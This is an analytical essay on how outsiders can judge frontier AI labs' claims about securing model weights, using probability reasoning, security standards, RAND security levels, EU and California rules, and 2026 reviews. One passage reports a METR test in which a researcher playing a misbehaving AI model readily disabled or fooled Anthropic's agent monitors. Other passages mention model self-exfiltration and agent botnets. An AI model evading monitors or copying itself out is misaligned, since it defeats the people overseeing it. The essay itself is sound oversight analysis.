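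Failures by well-funded defenders support a claim of infeasibility if the defender was really trying. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* lists Chinese operations that breached Microsoft, the US State Department and US telecommunications companies. These organisations are rich, but they run sprawling networks that huge numbers of people need to use. Brundage says damaging attacks typically exploit software or deceive people, and seldom involve breaking into anything like a deep vault. He thinks good design could make model weights more like the contents of a vault.

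Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz is a better test, because Iran took serious steps to protect it and Israel and the United States sabotaged it anyway. The comparison is still imperfect, because the saboteurs had to get something harmful into the plant, while someone stealing weights has to get a very large file out.

### A worked example

The illustrative numbers below show how the same evidence about a lab can affect two claims differently. One claim is that the lab cannot protect its weights against top-priority operations by the most capable states. The other is that it cannot reach SL3, the level meant to stop criminal groups and most insiders. Both claims start at even odds, and the calculation assumes that once we know whether a claim is true, one piece of evidence does not change the probability of another.

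| Evidence | Probability if unreachable | Probability if reachable | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab lacks a baseline control | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| The lab has published no gap analysis | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.63 |
| States lose their own best-guarded secrets (used only for the claim about states) | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Other industries meet a similar standard (used only for the claim about SL3) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.11 |

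A lab that falls short of a security level is more likely to lack a baseline control if the level is reachable, because it must then have fallen short through lack of effort. It might lack the control even if the level is unreachable, since haste and disorganisation are common anyway. Similarly, a lab has little to gain from publishing an analysis of its gaps unless it has found a real bottleneck.

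If nobody can stop the best state operations, states will almost certainly lose some of their own best-guarded secrets. They might also lose them through carelessness even if good protection is possible, which is why the second probability is as high as 0.5.

For top state operations, the odds are 1 × 0.67 × 0.63 × 1.8, or 0.75, which is a probability of about 43 per cent. For SL3, the odds are 1 × 0.67 × 0.63 × 0.11, or about 0.046, which is a probability of about 4 per cent.

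The two signs of neglect, which are the same in both calculations, would on their own reduce the probability of either claim from 50 per cent to about 29 per cent. For SL3, the success of other industries lowers it further, and together with the neglect all but refutes the claim. For top state operations, the failures of states raise the probability back to close to 50 per cent. A critic who proves that a lab neglected basic security may therefore have won the argument about criminals but barely changed the one about states.

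The result for SL3 is also much more robust. An understaffed security team could explain both the missing control and the missing gap analysis, so counting both may partly count the same fact twice. Without the gap analysis, the SL3 claim rises only to 7 per cent, but the claim about states rises to 55. Someone who starts with odds of 3 to 1 in the lab's favour and uses all the evidence ends at 12 per cent for SL3 and 69 for states. No reasonable adjustment of this kind makes the SL3 claim probable, but the claim about states remains open because small changes can move it above or below 50 per cent.

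### Hidden successes and hidden thefts

A list of famous breaches cannot show how often good defences fail, because successful defences rarely make the news and sometimes the defender does not know that anyone attacked. The same five reported breaches could come from six serious attempts, which would suggest that defence is nearly hopeless, or from five hundred, which would suggest that it usually works.

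Undetected theft biases the evidence in the other direction. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, and the trade publication SecurityWeek warns that someone could steal and misuse weights without anybody knowing. Even thefts that run up a bill can go unnoticed. Martin links to a report that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had a key to paid AI services stolen and that nobody noticed for weeks. Someone who ran copied weights on their own machines would not run up a bill for the lab to notice.

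A lack of publicly known thefts is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that no theft has happened. Suppose a theft of weights would have a 30 per cent chance of becoming public within a year. A year without such news would then have a probability of 0.7 if someone had stolen the weights and 1 if nobody had, so it would lower the odds of a theft by only 30 per cent. It would be stronger evidence if detection were better, so an outsider should ask how a lab would know if someone had stolen its weights.

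Nobody knows how large either distortion is, so there is no reason to assume that they cancel out.

A lab may also stay silent for good security reasons, since publishing its network layout and unrepaired weaknesses would help attackers. The worked example therefore gives even a lab with a real bottleneck only a 50 per cent chance of publishing a gap analysis. But a lab can explain a design without exposing its own systems. Anthropic, for example, has published a paper on design principles and security risks for confidential inference, which means running a model inside protected hardware. The paper's stated limits include covering the model's confidentiality only during inference, and not insecure backups of the weights. A lab could describe a bottleneck in the same general terms, or show the details to a reviewer who publishes only a conclusion.

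### Claims that no result could refute

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, explains in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016) that a successful attack shows that a system was insecure, but no observation can show that a system is secure, because an attack may still come. Years without a known theft therefore can't disprove the claim that nobody can protect a model from states. Its proponents can always say that the theft hasn't happened yet or that nobody has noticed it.

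A deadline helps, but vague conditions can still make a claim impossible to refute. Herley's example is the phrase "a sufficiently motivated attacker". If an attack fails, someone can always say that the attacker was not motivated enough. "A determined state" has the same flaw unless the speaker specifies a budget and a time limit.

Claims about what AI can do are also hard to disprove. Johnson (2026), in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, reports a warning by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could create a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, "capable of" taking over the internet. Even if the internet survives that period, the swarm might still have been capable of taking it over. Martin objected that Amodei had not explained how the attack would work, how the botnet would persist or how it would escape law enforcement.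 With those details, other experts could at least check the individual steps.

Critics of the labs sometimes make bolder claims that are easier to test. Matt Tait, a former security specialist at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, said there was "a zero chance" that Anthropic's most capable models could extract themselves and run in the wild, because the machines they need essentially exist only in data centres. One confirmed case would refute this. His argument can also be challenged without one, because it depends on models being unable to take over enough machines in someone else's data centre.

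Herley argues that a problem can also look impossible because people treat measures that are sufficient to stop an attack as necessary. If they do this often enough, they can end up with a list of requirements that nobody can meet. For example, using a different random password for every account is sufficient to stop one stolen password from opening other accounts. Someone with 100 accounts who treated this as necessary would have to memorise the equivalent of the first 1,362 digits of pi, even if the passwords were only fairly modest in strength.

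The same can happen with SL5 if someone finds one measure in RAND's benchmark that a working lab cannot adopt and concludes that the whole level is impossible. Since the benchmark is not the only way to meet the level, a lab that makes this argument should explain why no substitute for that measure would work.

Herley's remedy is to state in advance what result would count against the claim. A lab might predict that twenty skilled testers with ordinary employee logins could copy a dummy file the size of its weights within six months, whatever defences it built. If the testers failed, the lab's claim that security is infeasible would lose support, while if they succeeded against a serious attempt at defence, so would its critics' claim that the lab has made too little effort. This test would provide evidence about SL3 and perhaps about routine state operations, but it couldn't reproduce a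 top-priority operation with a billion-dollar budget.

Optimists can also set targets that can be checked. In *Security*, a talk given in May, Thiergart (2025) described a task force of around 40 people from across the industry that aimed to give US labs the option of deploying SL5 within three years. If no usable option exists by May 2028, that will count against the optimists. If one exists and no lab adopts it, the labs will find it harder to blame a lack of technology.

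### Who gains from each answer

A lab has several reasons to overstate how hard its models are to secure. If protection is impossible, the lab can't be blamed for failing to provide it. The claim also strengthens the case for government help and for rules that bind its rivals, and it suggests that the lab's models are valuable enough for a state to want. Martin's title refers to "fear, uncertainty and doubt" (FUD), a term security professionals use for vendors' attempts to frighten customers into buying, and he applies it to AI companies.

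But a lab also has reasons to understate the difficulty. Customers and investors want to hear that their data and money are safe. Regulators might restrict a model that its developer admits it cannot protect, and a lab's own policy might require a pause. Brundage notes that if the public never learns of a hack, the company may lose neither money nor reputation, even though its users and national security suffer.

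Parts of the same statement can deserve different weight as evidence. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic conceded in its August risk report that its safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers using chains of previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic added that no frontier developer met that bar. The admission about its own safeguards is fairly strong evidence because it could drive away customers. The claim about other developers needs more independent support because it makes the admission less embarrassing.

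The labs' critics also have commercial interests. Two of the experts Johnson quotes in support of established controls work for the security companies SentinelOne and Merlin Group. Alspach (2026), in *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams*, reports that executives at security vendors and resellers think businesses can no longer assume that an AI provider's built-in safeguards will be enough, and their companies sell the additional protection. These critics may still be right, since people who sell security controls also tend to know how they work. Matt Hartman of Merlin Group also said that the controls would involve trade-offs in capability and speed, which is more credible because someone selling controls has little reason to volunteer it.

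Campaigners for a pause in AI development benefit if nobody can secure the models, and those who want the labs held legally liable benefit if the labs were negligent. Researchers who design secure data centres need the problem to be solvable but not yet solved. Former officials may favour a larger role for government. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said that the labs' spending on cybersecurity did not match what they said about the risks, and that they should be required to do more. Anyone who could see the labs' budgets could check for this mismatch, whatever her motives.

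Arguments from motive can easily go too far. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026) objects to critics who assume that anyone calling for AI regulation or cooperative safety measures wants to hype a product or keep out competitors. He signed the petition named in the title and believes that the other signatories he knows are sincere. Sincere people can still be mistaken, though, and sincere employees may know little about their company's security. A speaker's motive affects how much weight a claim deserves only by changing how likely they would be to make it if it were false.

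## Comparing a lab with established security standards

Outsiders can check a lab against security standards, and the result depends less on anyone's motives. A standard lists controls, specific measures such as multi-factor login or a deadline for installing updates. Each established control has a known purpose, a roughly known cost and a record of use in other organisations.

A lab that lacks such a control may have a good reason other than impossibility. It may use a substitute, the control may not fit the way its researchers work, or managers may have judged that the money would do more good elsewhere. The lab can state these reasons, and other people can examine them. The recent SL5 standard has no record of use yet, so falling short of it is much weaker evidence about a lab's effort than falling short of an established standard.

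### What the general standards can show

The easiest standard to start with is the CIS Controls, published by the Center for Internet Security, a US non-profit. Implementation Group 1, the first of its three groups, contains 56 basic safeguards meant for every organisation, including small firms with little security expertise. They include keeping a list of all devices and software, requiring multi-factor login for administrators and remote access, installing updates at least monthly and making backups. A company that trains frontier models cannot plausibly call any of these impossible. But passing shows only that a lab does the basics, because the group is meant to stop untargeted attacks and leaves out penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break in.

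The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes several of the other candidates. Its Special Publication 800-53 is a catalogue of more than a thousand controls for federal agencies, which choose a low, moderate or high baseline based on how much harm a failure would do. A lab's claim to be "aligned with 800-53" means little until the lab names the baseline and the systems it applies to. FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for US agencies, builds on this catalogue, and RAND includes the FedRAMP High standard at SL4.

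Special Publication 800-171 is a better comparison for a private lab. It contains roughly a hundred requirements for companies that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. RAND includes it at SL3, together with the top level of the Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Defence contractors that hold such information have had to follow 800-171 since the end of 2017, and many are small manufacturers with far less money than a frontier lab. The Pentagon introduced CMMC partly because it could not rely on contractors' own word that they complied, and a lab's word deserves similar caution.

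NIST's Secure Software Development Framework covers how a company writes, protects and repairs its code, and RAND expects labs to follow it from SL2 upwards. In 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, which extends those practices to training data and model weights. A lab that follows both has probably thought about security while building its systems. This doesn't show whether an intruder could copy the weights, because a development framework isn't a test of the finished defences.

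ISO 27001 certification and SOC 2 reports both require an outside auditor. ISO 27001 is an international standard for running a security programme. The company decides which part of its business to certify, assesses the risks there and explains any omissions from the standard's 93 reference controls. For a SOC 2 report, an auditor examines controls that the company has chosen, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report covers whether they worked over several months.

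An audit of real systems is stronger evidence than a company blog post. But a certificate for the service a lab sells to businesses may not cover the cluster where it trains its next model, so anyone who relies on a certificate should read its scope first.

### Measures written for model weights

Most general security standards are designed for ordinary company systems, such as email, documents and customer databases. RAND adapted them to model weights and attached numbers to many of the measures, so people can ask a lab precise questions.

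| Area | SL1 | SL2 | SL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software updates | Within two weeks, or a month in difficult cases | 7 days for personal devices, 21 for production systems | 2 and 7 days for critical updates |
| Copies of the weights | Encrypted, mostly at ordinary cloud providers | Only on servers, with a search for stray copies or a block on making them | A few central locations, on machines with no other use |
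| Testing | Internal review at least once a year | Penetration test by an accredited outside firm | Elite outside team with access to designs and code |
| Security staff | Possibly one person | Qualified people on call at all hours | Two dozen people or 5 per cent of staff, whichever is larger |

At SL3, even authorised researchers may not work with the weights in a way that lets them leave with a copy. RAND offers three ways to continue research under this rule. Researchers can use functions that the security team has checked, which return results without revealing the weights. They can run any code they like on a server that limits how much data comes out. Or they can work freely on an isolated computer, in a room where no storage device goes in or out. RAND suggests limiting access to the server to 100 people and access to the isolated computer to 50.

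Controls with the same name can differ greatly in strength. In one of RAND's examples, a server releases 400 kilobytes an hour, or about 3.5 gigabytes a year, which is 0.35 per cent of a one-terabyte model. In another, a monthly quota for fifty accounts would allow up to 600 gigabytes a year. A lab that announces "output limits" could mean either, so an outsider needs to know how much data the limits allow out.

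SL3 also requires an insider-threat programme. The lab must check every employee's background, screen people with access to the weights every six months and train staff to report suspicious behaviour. RAND cites a US defence department report on employees convicted of taking data. In almost 40 per cent of those cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. This is a reason to expect such programmes to catch some thieves, but not all.

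Some SL3 measures have weaker support. Many experts think honeypots, which are fake targets that raise an alarm when someone accesses them, don't work. The experts RAND consulted also argued heatedly about output limits, which some considered extremely useful and others ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. A lack of honeypots is therefore poor evidence that a lab has neglected security, and much weaker evidence than a missing inventory of weight copies.

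In 2024 RAND picked out eight urgent priorities for frontier labs:

- a security plan that covers all the ways someone could steal the weights
- few copies of the weights, all on monitored systems
- few people with access to them
- interfaces that make the weights hard to copy
- an insider-threat programme
- several layers of defence
- realistic attack tests by skilled outsiders
- confidential computing

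RAND judged that labs could achieve most of these measures within about a year if they made them a priority. The exception was confidential computing, which it considered harder. It also judged that no lab had yet put all of the measures fully in place. An established lab has now had about two and a half years, so it can hardly blame a shortage of time if it still lacks one of the easier measures.

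### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to protect them adequately against theft. Following a voluntary Code of Practice is one way to comply. The code's security rules are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which independent experts drafted assuming it would cover only 5 to 15 companies. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code in 2025, while Meta declined. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties applied to new models from 2 August 2025, and enforcement was due to begin a year later.

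A company that signs the European Commission's AI code of practice must set a Security Goal, which specifies the attackers its defences should stop. These must include insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. The code doesn't explicitly list state attackers, but a company that expects them must include them too. The company must also describe the security it would need at each of its own risk thresholds and estimate when it will have a model that passes the next one. Public claims that security is impossible often leave out both the attackers and the date.

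The Code then lists specific controls, including multi-factor login, regular updates, a register of every place that holds the weights, strong encryption, background checks and limits on how many people can reach the weights through unprotected interfaces. It also treats a model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider threat and requires the company to run such models in sandboxes. Most of the list overlaps with RAND's measures up to SL3 but lacks RAND's numbers. For example, the Code requires a limit on the number of people with access but lets the company choose it.

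Under the Code, a company may replace most of the listed controls with alternatives that achieve the same objective if it justifies the change to the EU's AI Office. So a signatory that says one of these controls is impossible still has to find a substitute. The Code is weakest on outside checking, because it requires independent security reviews only if the company's own expertise is inadequate, and then only "as appropriate".

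The company must give the AI Office a report on each model by the time of release, normally without redactions. The report must explain how the company's security meets the goal and how far it follows guidance such as RAND's. It must also justify the company's conclusion that the remaining risks, including those from theft, are acceptable, because the company is not allowed to release the model otherwise. A company that thinks a theft would do limited harm could tell the public that a state could steal its model and tell the AI Office that the risk is acceptable without contradicting itself. But it should then be willing to say publicly that it thinks the harm would be limited.

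### What California requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Its fullest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires them to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they use national and international standards and how they protect unreleased model weights from insiders and outsiders. They must follow the framework, review it every year and publish their reasons for any material change within 30 days. They may redact details for security reasons, but they must describe the kind of information removed and keep the full version for five years.

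The law sets no minimum level of security, so a developer could comply by accurately describing weak protection. But it bans materially false statements about whether a developer follows its framework, unless the developer spoke in good faith and on reasonable grounds. This makes a security claim in a framework more credible than the same claim in a press release. The penalty is modest because the California Legislature capped fines at $1 million per violation, at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company large enough to have these duties.

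SB 53 will not reveal most thefts of model weights. A developer has 15 days to report a theft to the state, but only if it has caused death, injury or a catastrophe as the law defines it. A quiet theft by a rival or a foreign intelligence service would usually not qualify, so the lack of a report is very weak evidence that no theft has happened. Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights should count as a critical incident.

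### How to score a lab

An outsider can compare a lab with a standard in five steps.

1. Choose the level that fits the claim. SL3 fits a claim about criminals or insiders. It is also the place to start for a claim about states, because RAND's SL4 and SL5 include every control from the levels below. RAND's levels do not cover containment, so use network separation and the EU Code's sandbox rule for that.
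2. List the controls at that level, and accept a substitute if it does the same job.
3. Mark each control as shown, asserted, absent or unknown. "Shown" requires evidence from someone other than the lab, such as an audit of the right systems. "Asserted" means that the lab says it has the control. "Absent" means that the lab or a reliable outsider says it does not.
4. Note how old the control is, what it costs and who else uses it. A gap counts most against a lab if the control is old, cheap and common.
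5. Turn every "unknown" into a question for the lab. Silence begins to count against the lab only if the answer would not help attackers, or if the lab also refuses to answer a reviewer in confidence.

Adding up the marks would be a mistake, because strong controls in one area do not make up for a gap in another.

### Ten controls at Anthropic

Anthropic's public documents are detailed enough to try this comparison. When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it said that it used more than 100 security controls. It named a handful of them, and its full report highlighted the same ones. The table scores ten measures based on those statements and the company's policies and risk reports. The scores describe Anthropic's stated position, and an inspector might find that more or less is in place.

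| Control and RAND level | Use elsewhere and main cost | Score | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people approve access to the weights (SL3) | Banks do this for large payments; staff time | Asserted | Named in May 2025 |
| Strict approval of changes to sensitive code (SL3) | Normal at large software companies; slower changes | Asserted | Named in May 2025 as "change management" |
| Only approved programs run on staff computers (SL4) | Australian government agencies, for over a decade; support work | Asserted | Named in May 2025 |
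| Limits on data leaving secure systems (SL3) | Unusual in this form; engineering and slower research | Asserted | Described in May 2025 as preliminary |
| Regular attack tests by outside experts (SL3) | Card-payment firms, every year; fees | Asserted | Part of the 2025 policy |
| Tracking of every copy of the weights (SL2) | Inventories are among the CIS basics; low cost | Unknown | Not among the controls highlighted |
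| No more than 20 people able to copy the weights (SL3) | Access limits are common, but this number is RAND's; slower research | Unknown | "Relatively small" number of potential thieves, no figure |
| No permanent access to the weights (SL3) | Available in commercial products; a short delay per request | Unknown | Planned in October 2024; the 2025 policy still mentions standing access |
| Critical updates within 2 or 7 days (SL3) | Updating is universal advice, but these deadlines are strict; testing and downtime | Unknown | Not among the controls highlighted |
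| Protection against insiders with access to the weights (SL3) | US agencies with classified networks have needed insider programmes since 2011; screening and monitoring | Absent | Outside the ASL-3 standard in 2025, and still not covered in August 2026 |

Five controls are asserted, four are unknown and one is absent. None counts as shown, because all the evidence comes from Anthropic. An outside review of the systems these controls cover could provide independent evidence.

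Anthropic's claims about its controls are also evidence about what other labs can do. It says it uses two-person approval and limits outgoing data while operating as a frontier lab, and it has described the overall cost of ASL-3 as reasonable. A competitor that called either control impossible would have to explain how its own situation differs. Anthropic also appears to go beyond SL3 by strictly controlling which programs can run, which RAND does not expect until SL4. Anthropic's 2025 estimate that 5 to 10 per cent of its employees would work on security could meet RAND's minimum for SL3, depending on which jobs are counted.

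Anthropic could settle most of the unknowns by stating how many people can copy the weights, whether anyone still has permanent access, how long critical updates take, and whether it has a complete register of copies. Disclosing the number of people or days would give an attacker little help. Scoring these controls doesn't require names or server locations, which would help an attacker much more. Anthropic's compliance framework under SB 53 would be a natural place to publish the answers.

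Anthropic justified the missing protection against insiders by a judgement about risk, so the gap doesn't support a claim that SL3 is impossible, but it doesn't prove carelessness either. The EU Code makes that judgement harder to defend, because its Security Goal must include insider threats and its background checks apply specifically to people who can access the weights.

Experience elsewhere shows that organisations can run programmes to guard against insiders, though it does not show that these programmes reliably work. The CIA lost a large collection of hacking tools to an insider in the Vault 7 leak, despite far stricter vetting than any AI company uses. A lab could reasonably say that it cannot guarantee protection against a skilled insider, but not that it is unable to screen staff, monitor access and limit the number of people involved.

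The same scoring works for containment. Anthropic's score for disconnecting test environments from the internet by default would have moved from "absent" to "asserted" with its 2026 commitment.

### How often other organisations miss the basics

It would be unfair to hold labs to a standard that nobody else meets, but many of the experts RAND consulted thought that plenty of organisations, inside and outside AI, already had many of the lower-level security measures. RAND also notes that most companies have some form of multi-factor login. In their RAND report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the basic protections for research secrets as largely an extension of established company controls, and add that most frontier developers might already be using them.

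Having a control is easier than applying it everywhere. RAND cites figures from early 2024 showing that automated scans found known vulnerabilities or other security problems on about 40 per cent of websites. Between 2015 and 2018, the criminals behind the SamSam ransomware made millions of dollars using flaws that had been public since 2010 to 2012. Even LastPass, which sells a password manager, had a breach that began with outdated software on an employee's personal computer, although a fix had been available for more than two years.

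One forgotten computer is therefore weak evidence that a lab is unusually careless. A lab has a more serious problem if it sets no deadline for updates or has no way of finding machines that miss one. A frontier lab should be compared with banks, large cloud providers and defence contractors, because it has more money than most companies and something that states may want to steal.

In *Cybersecurity's Original Sin (Part 1/4)*, the security blogger vtrandy (2026) examines ten common security failures that the SANS Institute, a training organisation, listed in 2001, and judges that nine still cause break-ins. The clearest improvement was in default passwords, where regulation and damage to companies' reputations forced change. The ratings are the blogger's own, and the article openly argues for making software vendors liable. But if known fixes go unused for 25 years until outside pressure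 forces companies to adopt them, incentives are a more likely explanation than technical limits.

The blogger also objects that standards such as ISO 27001 check whether controls exist, not whether they keep attackers out. RAND's examples support this. Lapsus$, a loose group that included teenagers, obtained sensitive information from Microsoft, Nvidia, Okta and Samsung. Microsoft and Okta, which sells login security, both held ISO 27001 certificates. A lab with a full set of certificates could be breached too, so certificates are more useful for ruling out a lab's excuses than for proving that its weights are safe.

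### Controls that get in the way of research

Ordinary standards work best when few people need the protected asset and they use it in predictable ways. A bank clerk, for example, doesn't need to download the whole customer database. But AI researchers run new code on the weights every day and sometimes examine them directly. RAND acknowledges that many existing methods fail all three of its SL3 options because they give the user full access to the weights. These methods include popular software for debugging and for interpretability research, which studies how a model works internally.

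Building a safe interface is also difficult. RAND gives the example of a seemingly harmless function that returns a single weight, which someone could call repeatedly until they had the whole model. A function that lets researchers choose how to score the model's errors can also leak the weights. The security team therefore has to check each interface for ways to steal the weights, and every new research method may need another review.

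Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights could not be secure unless at most a few dozen people had access, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. A lab's claim that an SL3 control would stop its research deserves more serious consideration than an excuse for missing updates. The lab should be able to say which tools need full access, how many people use them and why that work could not move to an isolated room.

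## What labs disclose and what outside reviewers find

The company's word is the only evidence for five of the ten Anthropic controls in the table above. An outsider needs evidence from someone else before counting any of them as shown. That evidence is weaker if a badly secured lab could easily have produced it too.

### Six sources, from easiest to hardest to fake

| Source | How a badly secured lab could still look good | What even an honest version may miss |
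|---|---|---|
| The lab's own statement | Write something reassuring | Almost everything |
| A detailed report | Omit or invent details, at the risk that staff or later events contradict them | Problems the lab has not noticed |
| A certificate | Choose a narrow scope or a lenient auditor | Systems outside the scope |
| A review from outside | Keep its weaknesses out of the reviewers' sight | Anything visible only from inside |
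| A review with internal access | Deceive people who can inspect its systems | What the reviewers lack the time or skill to check |
| An attack test with published results | Restrict the testers so much that they fail | Attacks beyond the testers' rules and budget |

An outside review is hard to fake because the lab cannot choose the reviewers' conclusions, but the review can still be wrong. Reviewers who see little of the lab may misjudge it, and a certificate may be more accurate than their review about the one system it covers.

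A lab's embarrassing admission deserves more trust than its place in the table suggests, because a company has no reason to invent a failure that makes it look bad. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters that screen for dangerous uses. But a lab can report only the problems it knows about, and Anthropic had not noticed this gap earlier.

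METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes an attack test in which a researcher from this non-profit evaluator spent weeks inside Anthropic, playing a misbehaving AI model and trying to get past the software that monitors Anthropic's agents. Disabling or fooling the monitors took only modest effort. However, Anthropic would have caught the attack almost immediately if it had also monitored the researcher's notes and brainstorming, so METR thought that current models would find it very hard to do the same. Critics and Anthropic could each accurately quote only the finding that supports their position. The test also concerned the control of AI agents, so it provides little evidence about whether a thief could copy the weights.

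### The ratings of December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to hackers working for China and other states. Two unnamed people familiar with the matter said both companies were at or just below SL3. According to Faisal, the reviews also warned of catastrophic misuse if someone stole the companies' most advanced models.

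In *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), Brianna Rosen agreed with the rating on the record. She has researched security at both labs and used to work for the National Security Council at the White House. She said the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", which she called well below what they would need against a state like China, and added, "we have been warning about this for years". In her view, better security would require labs to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their supply chains more tightly and give fewer employees access to sensitive information. She also wanted the government to share classified threat assessments and specialist expertise with the labs.

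In the same story, Anne Neuberger, who once led intelligence operations at the US National Security Agency, criticized the labs' spending. "The labs could do a lot more," she said, referring to their effort rather than their level of security.

Anthropic disputed the account of the reviews and said RAND had carried them out without access to Anthropic's internal systems. Reuters could not independently verify the story, and neither company immediately responded to requests for comment.

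The press coverage leaves some basic facts unclear. In its reply, Anthropic names RAND as the reviewer, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) credits RAND only with the standards the reviewers used. Mehta places the labs "at or below" SL3, which could include SL1, whereas Faisal and EconoTimes write "at or just below". None of the three describes what the reviewers examined or when.

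Two anonymous sources are also weaker evidence than two independent reviews, because both people may have read the same document. Rosen may have used it too. But she made a specific statement under her own name, and either company could rebut it with evidence. Anthropic's reported reply was about the reviewers' access, not about any control they had overlooked.

### What reviewers can establish without access

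Reviewers without internal access can read a lab's publications, scan its public websites, interview current and former employees and study past incidents. They cannot find out how many accounts can copy the model weights or check how quickly the lab updates its servers. These gaps make it much harder to show that a lab is secure than to show that it is insecure.

Suppose a security level required 30 controls and outside reviewers could check 10 of them. Finding one missing would show that the lab fell short of the level, but finding all 10 in place would leave the other 20 unverified. Even if each of those 20 independently had a 95 per cent chance of being in place, the chance that the lab had all of them would be only about 36 per cent.

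An outside review can therefore show that a lab is below SL3 more easily than it can show that a lab has reached it. Anthropic admits leaving out sophisticated insiders, whom SL3 covers, so anyone can find that gap without access to its systems. Rosen is therefore right, by Anthropic's own account, that the company is not fully at SL3, even if the RAND reviewers never saw its internal systems. Anthropic also admits leaving out skilled state attackers, so its objection does little to weaken the story's main conclusion.

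The rating of OpenAI depends more on the unnamed sources, because the company's 2025 security standard names no attackers to compare with SL3.

Reviewers without access to a lab cannot reliably determine how far below SL3 it is. A lab missing two controls and one missing fifteen could look the same from outside. The rating also describes only current security, so it does little to establish whether labs fall short because better security is infeasible or because they have made too little effort.

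In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most frontier labs were just finishing SL2 and moving towards a solid SL3, that a few of the most advanced might have started on parts of SL4, and that some were much further behind. She stressed that this was her own estimate and that no lab had published such a figure. If she was right, and the December 2026 ratings are too, OpenAI and Anthropic had still not clearly completed SL3 a year and a half later. That would be slow progress for companies that describe state hackers as a serious threat. But the later reviewers may have applied the scale more or less strictly than Thiergart did, and a lab that keeps adding staff and data centres has to work just to stay at the same level.

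### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Reviewers who saw more might have thought better of Anthropic's security, as the company's reply implies, or worse of it, as METR's work shows.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developer's intentions. They read the internal version of the August risk report but had no access to Anthropic's systems, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, more because the models' abilities were limited than because of the company's safeguards. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples Anthropic had removed from the public version led them to think its monitoring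 was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This monitoring is aimed at AI models rather than thieves, so the finding is only indirect evidence about how secure the weights are. But the same thing could easily happen with any security report. Descriptions of weaknesses help attackers most, so a lab that redacts its report for honest security reasons will mostly remove bad news. The full version will therefore probably look somewhat worse than the redacted one, even if nobody meant to mislead readers. The bias is smaller in a review by outsiders, who may have missed good controls as well as gaps.

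The terms of a review matter as much as the reviewers' access. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or redacted any part of it. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, it redacted nothing, and its feedback led only to minor changes that did not affect their conclusions. Without that statement, readers could not have known whether Anthropic had censored the review.

METR had more access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. Anthropic supplied the private report and extensive other non-public data. Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought that Anthropic's models might already have crossed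 the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

Neither review rated Anthropic's protection against theft. METR specializes in judging what AI models can and might do. To find out whether a spy could copy the weights, a lab would also need to give access to professionals who test networks by trying to break into them.

### What hiring, job advertisements and whistleblowers reveal

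*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises what the *Financial Times* found in November 2026 about the labs' defences against spies. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and uses turnstiles and "tented spaces" to close off parts of its offices. Its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and a former head of the National Security Agency sits on its board. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence services for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff, and a former deputy director of the CIA is on its national security advisory council. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need permission to enter the building where the company develops its most advanced AI.

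These measures are some evidence that the companies take spies seriously, but weak evidence of how secure the weights are. A company that mainly wanted to look safe could also hire a few well-known former officials, and even the best FBI veteran cannot make up for a flaw in the software that controls access to the weights. The hires are most relevant to bribery, planted employees and physical break-ins.

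Anthropic told the *Financial Times* that it has strict vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring, so an outside reviewer could score its insider programme as "asserted". But Anthropic does not claim that the programme would stop a sophisticated insider.

Before it listed its shares in November, Anthropic told investors in a filing that people using false identities had already tried to get jobs there and that it expected more attempts. It also warned that states and competitors could pressure its employees. Such warnings are weak evidence because companies routinely list hypothetical risks in these filings. The disclosure of past attempts is more informative, since investors may sue over false statements in a filing.

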